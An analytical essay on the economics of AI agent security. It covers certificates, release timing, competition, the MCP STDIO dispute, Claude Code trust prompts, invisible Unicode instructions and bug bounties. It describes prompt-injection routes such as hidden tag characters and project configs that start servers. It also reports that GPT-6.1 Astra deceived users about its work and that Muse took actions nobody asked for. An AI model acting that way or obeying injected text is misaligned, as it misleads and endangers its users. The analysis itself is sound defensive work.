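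Buyers of agents can make the same mistake with SOC 2, a common audit of a company's general security controls. Neelou and colleagues found almost no correlation between a vendor's certificates and its agent's defenses other than monitoring. Their scores are rough, which makes any correlation look weaker than it is, but SOC 2 was never meant to test whether an email can hijack an agent. The audits may also be unreliable. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) describes an anonymous whistleblower's accusation in March 2026 that Delve, a startup that automates such audits, fabricated evidence. According to Inc., Delve disputed this and said its reports were similar because they used standard templates.

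AIUC-1, a certificate that the startup AIUC launched in 2025, is more relevant because it covers prompt injection. AIUC tests a certified agent every quarter, and an outside auditor reviews the evidence once a year. Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that the vendor chooses the auditor and which agent the certificate covers. AIUC writes the rules, runs the technical tests, issues the certificates and sells insurance to the companies that earn them. Schellman, the first auditor, says AIUC also helps applicants fix gaps before it tests them. AIUC's founders reply that they would lose money on insurance if they certified bad agents.

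Anderson saw a similar arrangement fail with Common Criteria, an international scheme for evaluating security products. Because vendors paid the evaluators, they shopped around for the most lenient one. The scheme had not proved satisfactory in any of the half-dozen or so disputed cases Anderson worked on. AIUC-1's quarterly tests improve on a one-time evaluation, but a buyer needs to know what the tests covered. Cursor, whose coding agent has the certificate, offers the scope and detailed results through its website, and these are much more useful to a buyer than the logo.

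Even a mediocre certificate could help. In the example with $100 and $40 agents, suppose 80% of secure agents earn a certificate and 40% of insecure ones do. Two-thirds of certified agents are then secure, so buyers would pay up to $80 for one, just enough to cover the cost of building a secure agent. If the percentages were reversed, as they roughly were with TRUSTe, a certified agent would be worth $60, less than one picked at random.

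### Large corporate buyers

Before signing, a bank that wants 50,000 seats can hire people to attack the agent, ask for private test results and insist on changes. The lemons argument is much weaker for a buyer like this. If a vendor can prove to a quarter of the market that its agent is secure, it can charge those customers up to $100 a seat and stay in business.

The Agent Index can't show how often this happens, because Staufer and colleagues recorded only public information. In the index, 66% of the safety items for enterprise agents are blank, compared with 44% for chat agents, but enterprise vendors may answer the same questions privately for a customer about to spend millions.

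Whether Ana benefits from the bank's tests depends on how the vendor responds. When Microsoft fixed EchoLeak on its own servers, it protected every customer at once. But a vendor can satisfy the bank with an optional setting or a more expensive plan, and leave Ana's version as it was. Neelou and colleagues found that the controls for containing a hijacked agent are often switched off by default or cost extra.

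Large buyers also miss flaws. Microsoft 365 Copilot had many corporate customers, but it was outside researchers at Aim Labs who reported the EchoLeak flaw. A test before purchase goes out of date when the vendor updates the model or an employee connects a new tool. A company that builds agents on a platform like HubSpot's can't inspect the underlying model. Managers may also not look very hard. Anderson observed that they often buy products they know are inferior, or even defective, from big-name suppliers because they are less likely to be fired if something goes wrong.

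## Release dates, competition and the drift of safety standards

Buyers can't easily see how secure an agent is. A vendor that delays release by six months to improve security gives up six months of revenue for an improvement that few customers will notice, and may lose customers to a rival.

### Sell first, fix later

*Sell First, Fix Later* (Arora, Caulkins and Telang, 2006) models a company that decides when to release a program and how much to invest in fixing it afterwards. If the company waits, it can remove more bugs before anyone uses the program, but this delays both its revenue and customers' access to the program.

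A software patch costs about the same to write however many customers install it. A $1 million patch costs $10 per customer with 100,000 customers, and 10 cents with 10 million. A carmaker replacing a $200 part pays $200 for every car, however many it has sold. A software company therefore has a reason to release a buggy product early and fix it once the market has grown. Arora and colleagues find that, at comparable costs, a software monopolist releases a buggier product than a monopolist selling physical goods, and invests more in fixing it later.

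The paper also finds that a software monopolist releases its product later, and with fewer bugs, than would be best for society, so it is not a general criticism of early release.

In a hypothetical example, a million customers would each value a program at $100 if it came out in July. Getting it in January would be worth an extra $70 to half of them and an extra $30 to the other half, but bugs in the January version would cost each customer $40. Customers would gain an average of $50 from the earlier release and lose $40 to the bugs, so releasing in January would leave society $10 million better off.

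The vendor has to charge everyone the same price, so it waits until July, when it can charge $100 and earn $100 million. In January the less eager half of customers would pay only $90, so the vendor would earn $90 million by selling to everybody, or $65 million by charging $130 and selling only to the eager half.

This vendor waits because its customers know about the bugs and pay less. If they didn't know, it could charge everyone $130 in January and earn $130 million. It would then release in January even if the bugs cost each customer $60, which would leave society $10 million worse off than a July release. Security flaws in agents are more like these hidden bugs, since Ana can't see them and some of the victims aren't customers. The 2006 result is a good reason not to condemn early release in general, but it gives us little reason to be reassured about hidden flaws.

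Many agents run on the vendor's own servers. *Patching the Cloud*, a later paper on the same question, notes that a vendor of cloud software bears more of the cost of defects than a vendor whose customers run the software themselves. The cloud vendor has to deal with an outage, for example, but it still loses nothing when a stranger quietly collects Ana's guest list.

### Forty million against sixty

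Suppose a six-month delay would cost the vendor of an email assistant $40 million, while releasing it now would expose customers to an expected loss of $60 million. Delay makes financial sense for the vendor only if it bears more than two-thirds of that loss. A vendor that bears 5% would expect to lose $3 million by releasing now and $40 million by waiting, so it releases the assistant.

If the delay would remove the flaw and cost society the same $40 million, society would be $20 million better off if the vendor waited. But the vendor could also release now and patch soon afterwards. Suppose the patch costs $5 million and limits the customers' loss to $15 million. The table shows what each choice would cost the vendor.

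| Vendor's share of the loss | Release, never patch | Release, then patch | Delay | Cheapest for the vendor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | $3 million | $5.75 million | $40 million | Never patch |
| 20% | $12 million | $8 million | $40 million | Patch |
| 75% | $45 million | $16.25 million | $40 million | Patch |
| 100% | $60 million | $20 million | $40 million | Patch |

The bottom row is also the cost to society, so releasing early and patching is the best outcome here. A vendor will do this if it bears more than one-ninth of the loss. If it bears less, it will leave the flaw open, which costs society an extra $40 million. In this version of the example, the harm comes from the missing patch rather than the release date.

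The example assumes that the vendor knows how to write a patch. No patch can eliminate a model's susceptibility to injected text, and six more months of training would only reduce it. If no patch were possible and a delay prevented half of the $60 million loss, even a vendor that bore the whole loss would release now, because the delay would cost $40 million and save $30 million. This is probably the best argument for selling agents that attackers can sometimes hijack, but it doesn't excuse shipping flaws that are cheap to fix, like Claude's upload route.

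The vendor's $40 million may also overstate what a delay costs society. If half of it is sales that go to a rival instead, society doesn't lose that half, and the case for waiting is stronger.

### Becoming the default

A product has network effects when it becomes more useful as more people use it. Ana gains little directly if her neighbor uses the same assistant, but shops, banks and software developers will build connections to a popular agent first. MCP weakens the popular agent's advantage, because one connector can serve many agents. Switching is still a nuisance once Ana's assistant has learned her habits and she has linked it to a dozen accounts.

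Anderson argued in 2001 that in markets like this it is rational to ship now and get the product right by version three. A company that wants to own the dominant platform also needs outside developers, and strict security makes their work harder, so the company tends to add security after its platform has become dominant.

Delaying a release can cost a vendor far more than the losses in the earlier example. If a six-month delay cut a vendor's chance of becoming the default agent from 30% to 20%, and that position were worth $10 billion, the delay would cost the vendor $1 billion on average. Even if the vendor had to cover all of a $60 million loss to customers, it would still do better by not delaying. Most of that $1 billion isn't a cost to society, though, because another company would win the position instead.

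An earlier version of the sell-first model adds a competitor. Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) find that the company with the more valuable product always enters the market sooner than a monopolist would. It releases a product with more bugs, but also invests more in patches. Since a monopolist waits too long, some of this hurry is good for customers. In the model, though, customers benefit from the later patches, and a vendor has less reason to invest in patching flaws that customers can't see.

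Competition can also affect repairs after release. Arora, Forman and colleagues (2010), in *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities*, studied flaws that several vendors shared and found that competition influenced how long vendors took to patch them. Even vendors in different markets affected one another. Agents built on the same model also share flaws. Google's Antigravity and Jules, for example, were both vulnerable to invisible instructions. When one vendor repairs a shared flaw, other vendors' customers can ask why their products still have it. That pressure disappears if every product depends on one supplier for the repair.

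When a product wins the race for users, its flaws become more dangerous, because a larger network gives attackers more reason to look for vulnerabilities. Choi, Fershtman and Gandal (2005) build their model of internet security around this effect. Meta's personal agent, Muse, quickly became a large target. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, said in October 2026 that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts within a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*.

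### Evidence of pressure

Meta launched Muse on September 8, 2026, and OpenAI announced a competing agent, Dots, three weeks later. These dates show little about whether competitive pressure led OpenAI to cut corners, because it had presumably been building Dots for months.

Statements by the people involved are better evidence. Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that "commercial competition driving a race to the bottom is very real." Amodei runs Anthropic, so this is partly an admission about his own industry. It also supports the essay's case for legislation and for Anthropic as an example to others. Amodei thinks competition can raise standards as well. Anthropic asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which Anthropic practices won them over, and Amodei says those companies almost always become more interested in the practices.

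Jan Leike, who co-led a safety team at OpenAI, wrote on Twitter after resigning in May 2024 that safety culture and processes there had "taken a backseat to shiny products." Leike left after a disagreement with the company's leadership and was mainly worried about controlling much more powerful AI, so the statement is weak evidence about hijacked email assistants.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets out the safeguards that a model needs if it could cause severe harm. The April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust these requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.

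The framework was still in force in September 2026, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* used it to decide that a new model had reached the "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability and needed stronger safeguards. The 2025 clause shows that OpenAI expected a rival's release to put pressure on its standards, but not that OpenAI ever lowered them. The framework also concerns what people could do with a dangerous model, and a flaw that leaks Ana's files would normally be far too small to count.

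In CBS News' *Should you trust personal AI agents with your money and data?*, the cybersecurity expert Hed Kovetz says leading companies rushed agents like Muse and Dots to market without sufficient security. Kovetz may be right about the products' security, but his judgment doesn't show why the companies chose their launch dates.

The direct evidence of competitive pressure is therefore fairly good for the development of new models but thin for product security. None of these statements mentions a particular flaw that a company left unfixed because a rival was about to launch.

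### What Meta and OpenAI said at launch

Meta knew about prompt injection when it released Muse. On launch day, Meta vice president Sheasha (2026) wrote in *How We Built Safety Into Muse* that any agent like Muse would make mistakes and would sometimes "be attacked via the data it reads." Sheasha added that letting Muse run unattended inside Meta "didn't always work out as planned."

Meta's engineers designed Muse on the assumption that an attacker may already be influencing it. Each user gets a virtual machine in the cloud, and the agent runs in an isolated part of it. The agent never receives the user's real passwords. Everything it sends outside passes through a separate program, Sentinel, which it can't override. Other models outside the isolated area look for injection attempts. If this works as described, a hijacked Muse can do much less than a hijacked Antigravity could in 2025.

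Meta's announcement for the general public, *Introducing Muse* (2026), describes Muse as "secure, private". Most people who saw those words probably didn't read a 20-minute engineering post about how an attacker might get in.

Ten weeks later, Reuters' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* (2026) reported that Muse had been taking actions nobody asked for. In internal posts, Meta employees worried that it might be mixing up conversations from different accounts and exposing private data. These were concerns, not confirmed leaks, and they don't involve prompt injection. Meta had been using Muse internally since early 2026, but months of staff testing evidently hadn't settled how it would behave.

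On launch day, OpenAI also published *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), which describes a separate computer for each agent, rules that users can set, and an independent check before an agent acts. OpenAI knew from its published tests of GPT-6 Astra, the model behind Dots, that injections would sometimes succeed, so it relied on these safeguards to contain them.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was less forthcoming on stage. *OpenAI CEO announces new AI agent and avoids mention of security concerns* (Huamani, 2026) notes that he didn't mention the model OpenAI had decided the day before to hold back. OpenAI scrapped that model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because it regularly deceived users about what it had and hadn't done, according to *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026), which summarizes a report in the newsletter Platformer.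 This was a real sacrifice for safety, though a smaller one than it looks, since OpenAI could launch Dots on schedule with the older model.

### What a "research preview" changes

A company can release an unfinished agent as a "research preview", as Anthropic did with Cowork, instead of delaying it. The company uses the label to warn users to expect faults. It often also limits who can use the product, and only this limit reduces the harm from those faults.

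In the earlier example, an expected loss of $60 million spread over a million users is $60 each. Limiting a preview to 1,000 people would reduce the expected loss to $60,000, and the vendor would still learn how real users behave. This precaution is much cheaper than a six-month delay. Labeling the product a preview without limiting the number of users leaves the expected loss at $60 million, because an attack in a stranger's email works just as well on a preview. The label could even make the vendor less careful, because users who have accepted a warning are less likely to blame the vendor for a theft, which reduces the vendor's share of the loss.

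Companies can also keep calling a product a "beta" after the label no longer fits. Google did this with Gmail for five years, and by the end tens of millions of people depended on it.

In August 2025, Anthropic released its browser extension, Claude for Chrome, to only 1,000 subscribers. In its own tests, prompt injections had succeeded 23.6% of the time without safeguards and 11.2% with them, which would have been alarming in a product with millions of users. Anthropic opened the extension to all Max subscribers in November and to its other paying customers in December.

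The preview didn't reveal the ClaudeBleed flaw, which LayerX found only after the wider release. A small preview is good for finding problems that ordinary users run into, but criminals have little reason to study a product with 1,000 users, as the model by Choi and colleagues would predict. A preview without security incidents is therefore weak evidence that a product will be safe once it is popular.

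### Normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how NASA came to launch the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 despite years of warnings about the rubber seals in its booster rockets. Hot gas had damaged the seals on earlier flights, but every shuttle had returned safely. Engineers and managers gradually accepted damage that the original design didn't allow. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. Challenger launched on an unusually cold morning, a seal failed, and all seven people aboard died.

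Rehberger, who found many of the flaws of 2025, has applied the idea of the normalization of deviance to AI agents. A model's output is unreliable and sometimes under an attacker's control, so a careful designer wouldn't let it trigger dangerous actions unchecked. Companies let it anyway, and usually nothing visible happens. They then mistake the lack of a successful attack for good security and give the next product more freedom. In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Willison discusses Rehberger's essay and asks whether anyone will care about prompt injection before it causes economic harm that makes headlines.

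A release with no reported incident is some evidence that a product is safe, but less than it seems. Suppose a company thinks its design is equally likely to be good or bad. A good design has a 1% chance of a serious incident per release, and a bad one has a 10% chance. After five releases with no incident, the company should raise its confidence that the design is good from 50% to only 62%. If victims notice just one incident in ten, five releases with no reported incident should raise it to only 51%. A team that treats those five releases as proof of safety is relaxing its standards on very little evidence.

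Researchers' demonstrations are a bit like the shuttle's damaged seals, because both show a design failing without a disaster. Vendors are better placed than NASA in one way, because they can often switch off a vulnerable feature within hours, whereas NASA couldn't repair a shuttle during a launch.

If standards are drifting, as Rehberger argues, agents should get more access and need fewer approvals after each period without incidents. Claude Code's Auto Mode fits that pattern, but Anthropic also paid outsiders to attack it, which a complacent company wouldn't do. Muse is a better counterexample because Meta isolated it more strictly than many earlier agents were, even though no famous disaster had forced the change.

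Rehberger's explanation would also fail if there was never a standard to drift from. NASA had a rule about its seals and slowly stopped following it, but many AI companies may never have had a rule against letting untrusted text trigger actions. In that case they knowingly took the risk from the start, and the sell-first model describes them better. Internal records could settle this by showing whether managers weighed the risk and accepted it or stopped discussing it. Outsiders rarely see such records, so his explanation is plausible but mostly untested.

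### Companies that waited

Companies do sometimes hold a product back or release it slowly, but often for reasons unrelated to flaws like the one in Ana's assistant.

| Case | What the company did | Main concern |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First version of Claude, 2022 | Anthropic delayed it by about six months | Model risk |
| Microsoft Recall, 2024 | Microsoft withdrew it five days before launch | Product security |
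| Perplexity's Comet, 2025 | Perplexity hired outside testers before launch | Product security |
| Claude for Chrome, 2025 | Anthropic started with 1,000 users | Product security |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | OpenAI scrapped it | Model risk |
| Anthropic's next model, November 2026 | Anthropic delayed its training by at least six weeks | Theft of the model, and model risk |
| New frontier models from Anthropic, November 2026 | Anthropic paused general release until its filters improve | Misuse |

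Microsoft's Recall is the strongest case of a company delaying a product over a security flaw. It takes frequent screenshots of a Windows user's activity so that the user can search them later. Microsoft announced it in May 2024 as a headline feature of a new line of PCs. Researchers with early copies then showed that malicious software on the computer could read the stored text, because Recall kept it in an unencrypted database. Microsoft made the feature optional, then withdrew it, and released it generally in April 2025 with encryption and a sign-in check. The flaw was already in the news when Microsoft gave way, so people would have blamed the company for any theft, and it could expect to bear an unusually large share of the loss.

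Perplexity hired the security firm Trail of Bits to audit its AI browser, Comet, and the firm found four injection techniques that could extract private data from a user's Gmail. Perplexity launched the browser in July 2025. Later that month Brave, which makes a competing browser, reported another injection flaw in Comet, and Zenity was still demonstrating attacks on it in 2026. The audit was worth doing, but it could not show that Comet had no other flaws.

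Anthropic's first delay shows how waiting can put a company at a disadvantage. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that the company held back the first Claude because it wasn't sure of the model's safety properties. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, four months before Claude came out, and ChatGPT became the best-known chatbot. Nobody can know whether Claude would have taken that place if it had come out earlier, but a competitor could easily conclude that it is better to release first.

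The delay of November 2026 is more deliberate. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (ABC News, 2026) reported it on November 30, the day Amodei announced it. As quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says Anthropic wanted more time to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and to improve its alignment. Amodei also says no incident prompted the decision. Tightening standards without an incident is the opposite of the drift Rehberger describes. But the delay concerns a model that doesn't exist yet, and it doesn't change which mouse clicks Claude for Chrome accepts.

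Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in a race where leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the delay would postpone dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic's rivals are still training models, and Anthropic is continuing its own smaller-scale research. A company that slows down alone therefore sacrifices a lot for a small effect, which is a good argument for the legislation Amodei wants. Product flaws are different, because a vendor that delays its email agent for a week to fix a known flaw protects all of its own users, whatever its rivals do.

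## How responsibility passes from model maker to user

A vendor can fix a flaw in a week only if it controls the part of the product that contains it. Most agents have several layers, and different people control each one. One company trains the model. Others maintain the protocol that connects it to tools and the framework, which is ready-made code for building agents. A vendor turns these into an application, an employer may set it up for its staff, and the user runs it. When people at several layers could stop the same attack, each has a reason to leave the work to the others.

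### Free riding between layers

Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, distinguishes three ways in which a system's safety can depend on several people's work:

- **Total effort:** safety depends on the sum of everyone's work. Filters at several layers, each catching some injections, are roughly like this.
- **Weakest link:** safety depends on whoever does the least, as with the families guarding Anderson and Moore's city wall.
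- **Best effort** (Varian calls it "best shot"): safety depends on whoever does the most. Ana's guest list is safe if the model ignores the stranger, if the framework blocks the web request, or if her employer has turned off the web tool.

In Varian's model, each party weighs what a safe system is worth to it against the cost of its own work. In the weakest-link case, the party with the least to gain relative to its costs sets the level for everyone, because nobody gains by working harder than that party does. In the other two cases, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does all the work, even if another party could do it at lower cost.

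For example, suppose an agent with *x* units of security work stays safe with probability *x*/(1 + *x*). A unit costs the protocol's maintainer $1,000 and an application vendor $4,000. A safe agent is worth $4,000 to the maintainer and $100,000 to the vendor. The vendor buys four units for $16,000, which makes the agent 80% safe. Another unit would be worth only about $133 to the maintainer, less than its $1,000 cost, so the maintainer buys none. If the maintainer acted in both parties' interest, it would buy about 9.2 units for $9,200, and the agent would be 90% safe.

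Legal scholars call the party who can prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider. Making the maintainer pay for the vendor's losses would solve the problem in this example, because the maintainer would then care about the full $104,000. Varian warns that this rule is right only in special circumstances. When security depends on the weakest link, every party has to take care, so each needs its own required standard of care.

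The model also assumes that the parties can predict or see what the others do. In practice, a developer may assume that the protocol's code checks for dangerous commands, while the protocol's maintainers assume that the developer does.

### The dispute over MCP's local commands

Many MCP servers run on the user's computer. The application starts one by running a command from its configuration, then exchanges text with it through a channel called STDIO. Anthropic's official software development kit (SDK), the shared code for adding MCP to a product, runs whatever command it receives. If the command starts something other than an MCP server, the SDK returns an error, but the command has already run.

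Letting a configuration run commands is harmless as long as only the computer's owner can change it. OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains* (April 2026) describes products in which strangers could change it too. LangFlow, an IBM-owned tool for building AI applications, let anyone who could reach its web page add a "server" without logging in. Letta, a platform for building agents, hid the local option on its settings page, but its own servers still accepted local commands in an altered request. In Windsurf, a malicious web page could make the agent rewrite its own configuration, and the new command ran without further action by the user.

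OX Security, which sells protection against such flaws, contacted Anthropic in January 2026 and recommended changing the SDK. Anthropic replied that the behavior was "expected". Nine days after the first contact, it changed its security documentation to advise caution with STDIO, according to VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*. The researchers said this "didn't fix anything" and published their findings on April 15. Anthropic did not object to publication.

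By then OX Security's work had led to ten CVEs, each in a separate product and all rated high or critical. OX listed three of the products as patched and one as having added a warning. The flaws in the other six had only been reported. The maintainers of LangFlow, which had no CVE number, were especially slow to respond. OX reported the flaw on January 11, and they first acknowledged it on March 18, 66 days later.

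The headline figure of up to 200,000 vulnerable servers is mostly an extrapolation. The researchers found about 7,000 servers on public internet addresses with STDIO active, and the estimate adds about 28 more for each one they found. VentureBeat mentions a ratio behind the estimate but doesn't explain it. A server with STDIO active isn't necessarily exploitable, because an attacker still needs a way to change its configuration. The stronger evidence is that OX ran its own commands on six live services with paying customers.

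OX also contacted companies at other layers. flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* collects several of their replies.

| Layer | Who replied | Reply | Who that leaves to act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Protocol | Anthropic | The behavior is expected | Developers who use the SDK |
| Framework | LangChain | The application's author must check untrusted input | Application developers |
| Framework | FastMCP | The MCP specification calls for this behavior | The protocol's maintainers, if anyone |
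| Application | Cursor | The user has to accept the change | The user |
| Application | Google's Gemini CLI | Known issue, with no fix planned soon | Nobody |

The directories where people find MCP servers didn't do much checking either. OX submitted a harmless test server to 11 of them, and nine accepted it without a security review.

### The case for leaving the SDK alone

Anthropic's position is better than its one-word reply suggests. STDIO exists to start programs on the machine that configured it, and anyone who can edit that configuration can normally run commands there anyway. VentureBeat explains that restricting what STDIO can start would either break it or encourage attackers to hide harmful code inside a permitted program. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) project's own security policy similarly points out that a malicious server can already run code because somebody started it,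 and makes whoever deploys a server with reduced privileges responsible for isolating it. ARMO, another security company, complains that OX picked the tool with Anthropic's name on it when many tools on developers' computers run commands from configuration files.

One of OX Security's own attacks supports Anthropic's argument. Flowise is another tool for building agents, and its developers knew about the risk and permitted only certain programs. OX got around this in one step because one of the permitted programs can run other commands. An SDK that checked only program names would have the same weakness.

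OX also suggested changes that avoid this problem. The SDK could make developers list complete commands in advance, so that outsiders could only choose from the list. Or it could run other commands only if the developer had set an option with "unsafe" in its name. That option wouldn't stop an attack by itself, but developers would know from its name that the SDK wasn't checking commands for them.

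OX Security counts more than 200 affected open-source projects. If each needs a week of an engineer's time, patching them separately takes 200 weeks. Suppose a strict change to the SDK takes ten weeks but breaks 10,000 legitimate setups, each of which takes an hour to repair. The repairs add 250 working weeks, so the single change would take more time than the separate patches. If the 10,000 developers only had to set an option, at a minute each, they would add about four weeks instead. Some would set the option without adding any checks, so this change would prevent fewer attacks than 200 good patches. But it would also warn the developers of every future project, which the patches can't do.

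Future projects matter because developers keep making this mistake. OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* lists five other CVEs with the same cause, though different researchers had reported them as separate flaws in 2025 and 2026.

Anthropic is therefore right that running commands is the feature, and LangFlow's developers were wrong to offer that feature to anyone who could open a web page. But a clear warning in the SDK would take little work, and Anthropic was in a better position to add one than hundreds of small projects were. It put a warning in the documentation instead, where a developer in a hurry is less likely to see it. Varian's model may explain why this can happen even when the first party cares about security. If two parties value security about equally, the one that moves first can do nothing and leave the other to do the work or go without. Anthropic moved first here,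 since it published its SDK before other developers built on it.

### One keypress as consent

Cursor's reply makes the user the final safeguard. Anthropic took the same position on Claude Code in a dispute that became public in May 2026.

Developers often download projects written by strangers. When they open one, Claude Code asks whether they trust the folder, and pressing Enter means yes. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* shows that a project can include both an MCP server and a settings file that approves it. The server starts as soon as the developer presses Enter, before Claude has done anything, and can read files anywhere on the computer, including passwords and other projects.

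Earlier versions of Claude Code warned that a project's MCP configuration could run code, and let the developer trust the folder with MCP disabled. Version 2.1 replaced this with a general question about trust that doesn't mention MCP. It tells the developer that Claude will be able to "read, edit, and execute files here", although an MCP server's access isn't limited to the folder.

Anthropic rejected the report. The company considers the trust prompt the security boundary, so a developer who accepts it has consented to everything in the project's configuration. This is at least consistent with what Anthropic did in October 2025, when it fixed a flaw that let Claude Code start MCP servers before the developer had answered the prompt. Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may decide where the boundary is, but argues that people can't give informed consent to something the prompt doesn't mention.

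Adversa AI has the better argument here, partly because Anthropic treats another setting more cautiously. If a project tries to turn off approval for Claude's built-in tools, Claude Code shows a red warning and defaults to exiting. Anthropic says the two settings work on different surfaces and that the red warning is an extra layer of defense. That may describe the software fairly, but developers get no specific warning about the other danger, which is at least as serious.

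The consent argument doesn't work when nobody is there to consent. Many teams run Claude Code automatically on code that outsiders submit. The trust prompt doesn't appear in these runs, and Anthropic's official tool for them turns on the project's MCP servers by itself. The team chose to set this up, but that doesn't mean it agreed to trust every stranger who submits code.

Claude Code's rivals aren't much safer. Gemini CLI, Cursor's command-line tool and GitHub's Copilot CLI also start a project's servers once the developer accepts a prompt, and all three prompts default to yes. Gemini CLI lists the servers by name. Cursor's tool warns about MCP without listing them, and Copilot's prompt is as general as Claude Code's.

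The MCP standard already has a stricter rule for a similar situation. *MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) requires applications with one-click installation to show the exact command, warn that it may be dangerous and get the user's approval. Opening a project folder carries the same danger, but it isn't one-click installation, so Claude Code's prompt doesn't clearly break this rule.

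Even a detailed approval prompt can mislead users. In a later attack described by Adversa AI (2026), the user approved what looked like an ordinary file copy but overwrote the agent's configuration. OpenAI closed the report about its Codex tool, partly because the user had approved the copy. Anthropic also rejected the report, but then changed its prompt to show where the file would really go. That sensible change suggests that someone at Anthropic saw a problem with the old prompt.

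### Invisible instructions

Google's Antigravity and Jules both obey text that people can't see, and this weakness is a much easier case. Unicode, the standard that gives every character a number, includes "tag" characters that most programs don't display but Gemini can read as ordinary letters. An attacker can therefore put a paragraph of instructions in a file that looks empty to the person checking it.

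Software at the model layer could delete these characters before the text reaches Gemini, and every product built on Gemini would benefit. Without that filter, each developer has to learn about the problem and write their own. Google's own product teams didn't do this, so even within one company, it can happen that no team takes responsibility for the problem.

In September 2025 the security company FireTail reported the weakness in the Gemini app. Google replied that it wasn't a security bug and that attackers could exploit it only through social engineering (tricking people). In FireTail's tests, ChatGPT, Claude and Microsoft Copilot appeared to filter the characters, while Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek did not. So filtering is practical, and Google's reply leaves the problem to users who cannot see it.

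The filter would have small drawbacks. It could break the flag emojis for England, Scotland and Wales, which use tag characters, and it would interfere with the work of some researchers who want the model to see exactly what they send. Google could exempt those flags and let developers turn the filter off. Attackers could also try other invisible characters, so the filter would stop one trick but only reduce the risk from hidden text in general.

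### Warnings instead of defenses

Vendors often pass the remaining risk to users through warnings. In its documentation for the experimental agent features in Windows 11, Microsoft warns that malicious text in a document could make an agent steal data or install malware, and tells people to understand the security implications before turning the features on. OpenAI advises users of its Atlas browser to stay logged out of websites where possible, check confirmation requests carefully and give the agent narrow instructions. When Anthropic let Claude create files and run code in September 2025, it told users to watch Claude and stop it if it used data unexpectedly.

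Some of this is good advice. An agent that isn't logged in to Ana's bank can't transfer her money, and a narrow request gives it less reason to act on a stranger's email. Besides warning people, Microsoft left the features off by default, required an administrator to turn them on and gave agents a separate account on the computer.

Anthropic's advice is the least useful of the three, because it relies on the user to recognize an attack in progress. A month after Anthropic gave it, Rehberger used the feature it covered to send a user's chat history to a stranger, in a request to Anthropic's own address. Watching Claude doesn't help against a malicious project in Claude Code either, because the server starts before Claude does anything.

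People often ignore security prompts. *Android Permissions* (Felt et al., 2012) found that only 17% of people paid attention to permissions when installing an app, and only 3% of those surveyed could correctly answer all three questions about what permissions meant. Anthropic reports that users approve 93% of permission requests from its coding agent, Claude Code. Nearly all the requests are legitimate, so the approval rate doesn't prove that users aren't reading them. But a developer who gets 20 requests a day sees about 5,000 in a working year, and it is hard to stay alert for an attack that may never come.

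Many users eventually stop approving each step. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, so they were still supervising it in some way. But interrupting an agent that has misunderstood a task is much easier than noticing that someone has hijacked it. In a 2026 experiment on the HAT-Lab research platform, 303 people used agents that the researchers had secretly turned against them, and only 8.6% noticed.

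Warnings can work when they are rare and specific. *Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) studied more than 25 million browser warnings. Chrome users clicked past 70% of warnings about website certificates, which are often false alarms, but only about a fifth of malware and phishing warnings. Firefox users, who saw a different design, clicked past only 33% of certificate warnings. These results favor a warning like Claude Code's red one over its general question about trust. They also suggest that asking about every command would make people less careful with the few requests that matter.

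### Deployers who want the choice

Vendors can reply that the people who deploy agents know their own risks and want to decide for themselves. A company that runs an agent on an isolated machine with nothing worth stealing gains little from approval prompts. Some vendors rejected OX Security's reports for this reason, saying the commands ran inside a sandbox. OX agreed that a sandbox protects other users' data, though an attacker could still use the machine for free computing power. Companies can also be stricter than the vendor. For example, administrators can stop Claude Code from starting a project's own servers, and the project can't override them.

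This is a good reason to let people turn protections off, but a weak reason to leave them off by default. An expert who wants to run unlisted commands can change a setting in a minute, but someone who has never heard of STDIO won't know the setting exists. Deployers also have only part of the information they need. Ana's employer knows how valuable its files are, but the vendor knows which attacks researchers have reported and how often they work. Even if Ana reads every warning and accepts the risk, her guests haven't agreed to it.

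## What bug bounties pay for and what they exclude

A vendor that makes users responsible for a risk has little reason to pay people who report it. By May 2026, GitHub was telling security researchers that users are generally responsible for prompt injection through "content the user chose to feed to an AI tool," because they decided to trust that content. GitHub's bug bounty, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, will usually pay nothing for a report of such an attack.

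Outsiders found most of the publicly known flaws in AI agents, so bounty rules affect which flaws people look for and whether they tell the vendor first.

### From report to repair

Suppose a researcher discovers that Ana's assistant will send her files to a stranger's server. The researcher writes a report with a working demonstration and submits it, often through a platform such as HackerOne. The vendor or the platform then triages the report, checking whether the attack works, whether it is new and whether the program covers it. If the report passes, the vendor rates the flaw's severity and pays a reward based on the rating. Engineers fix the flaw, sometimes before the payment and sometimes long after it.

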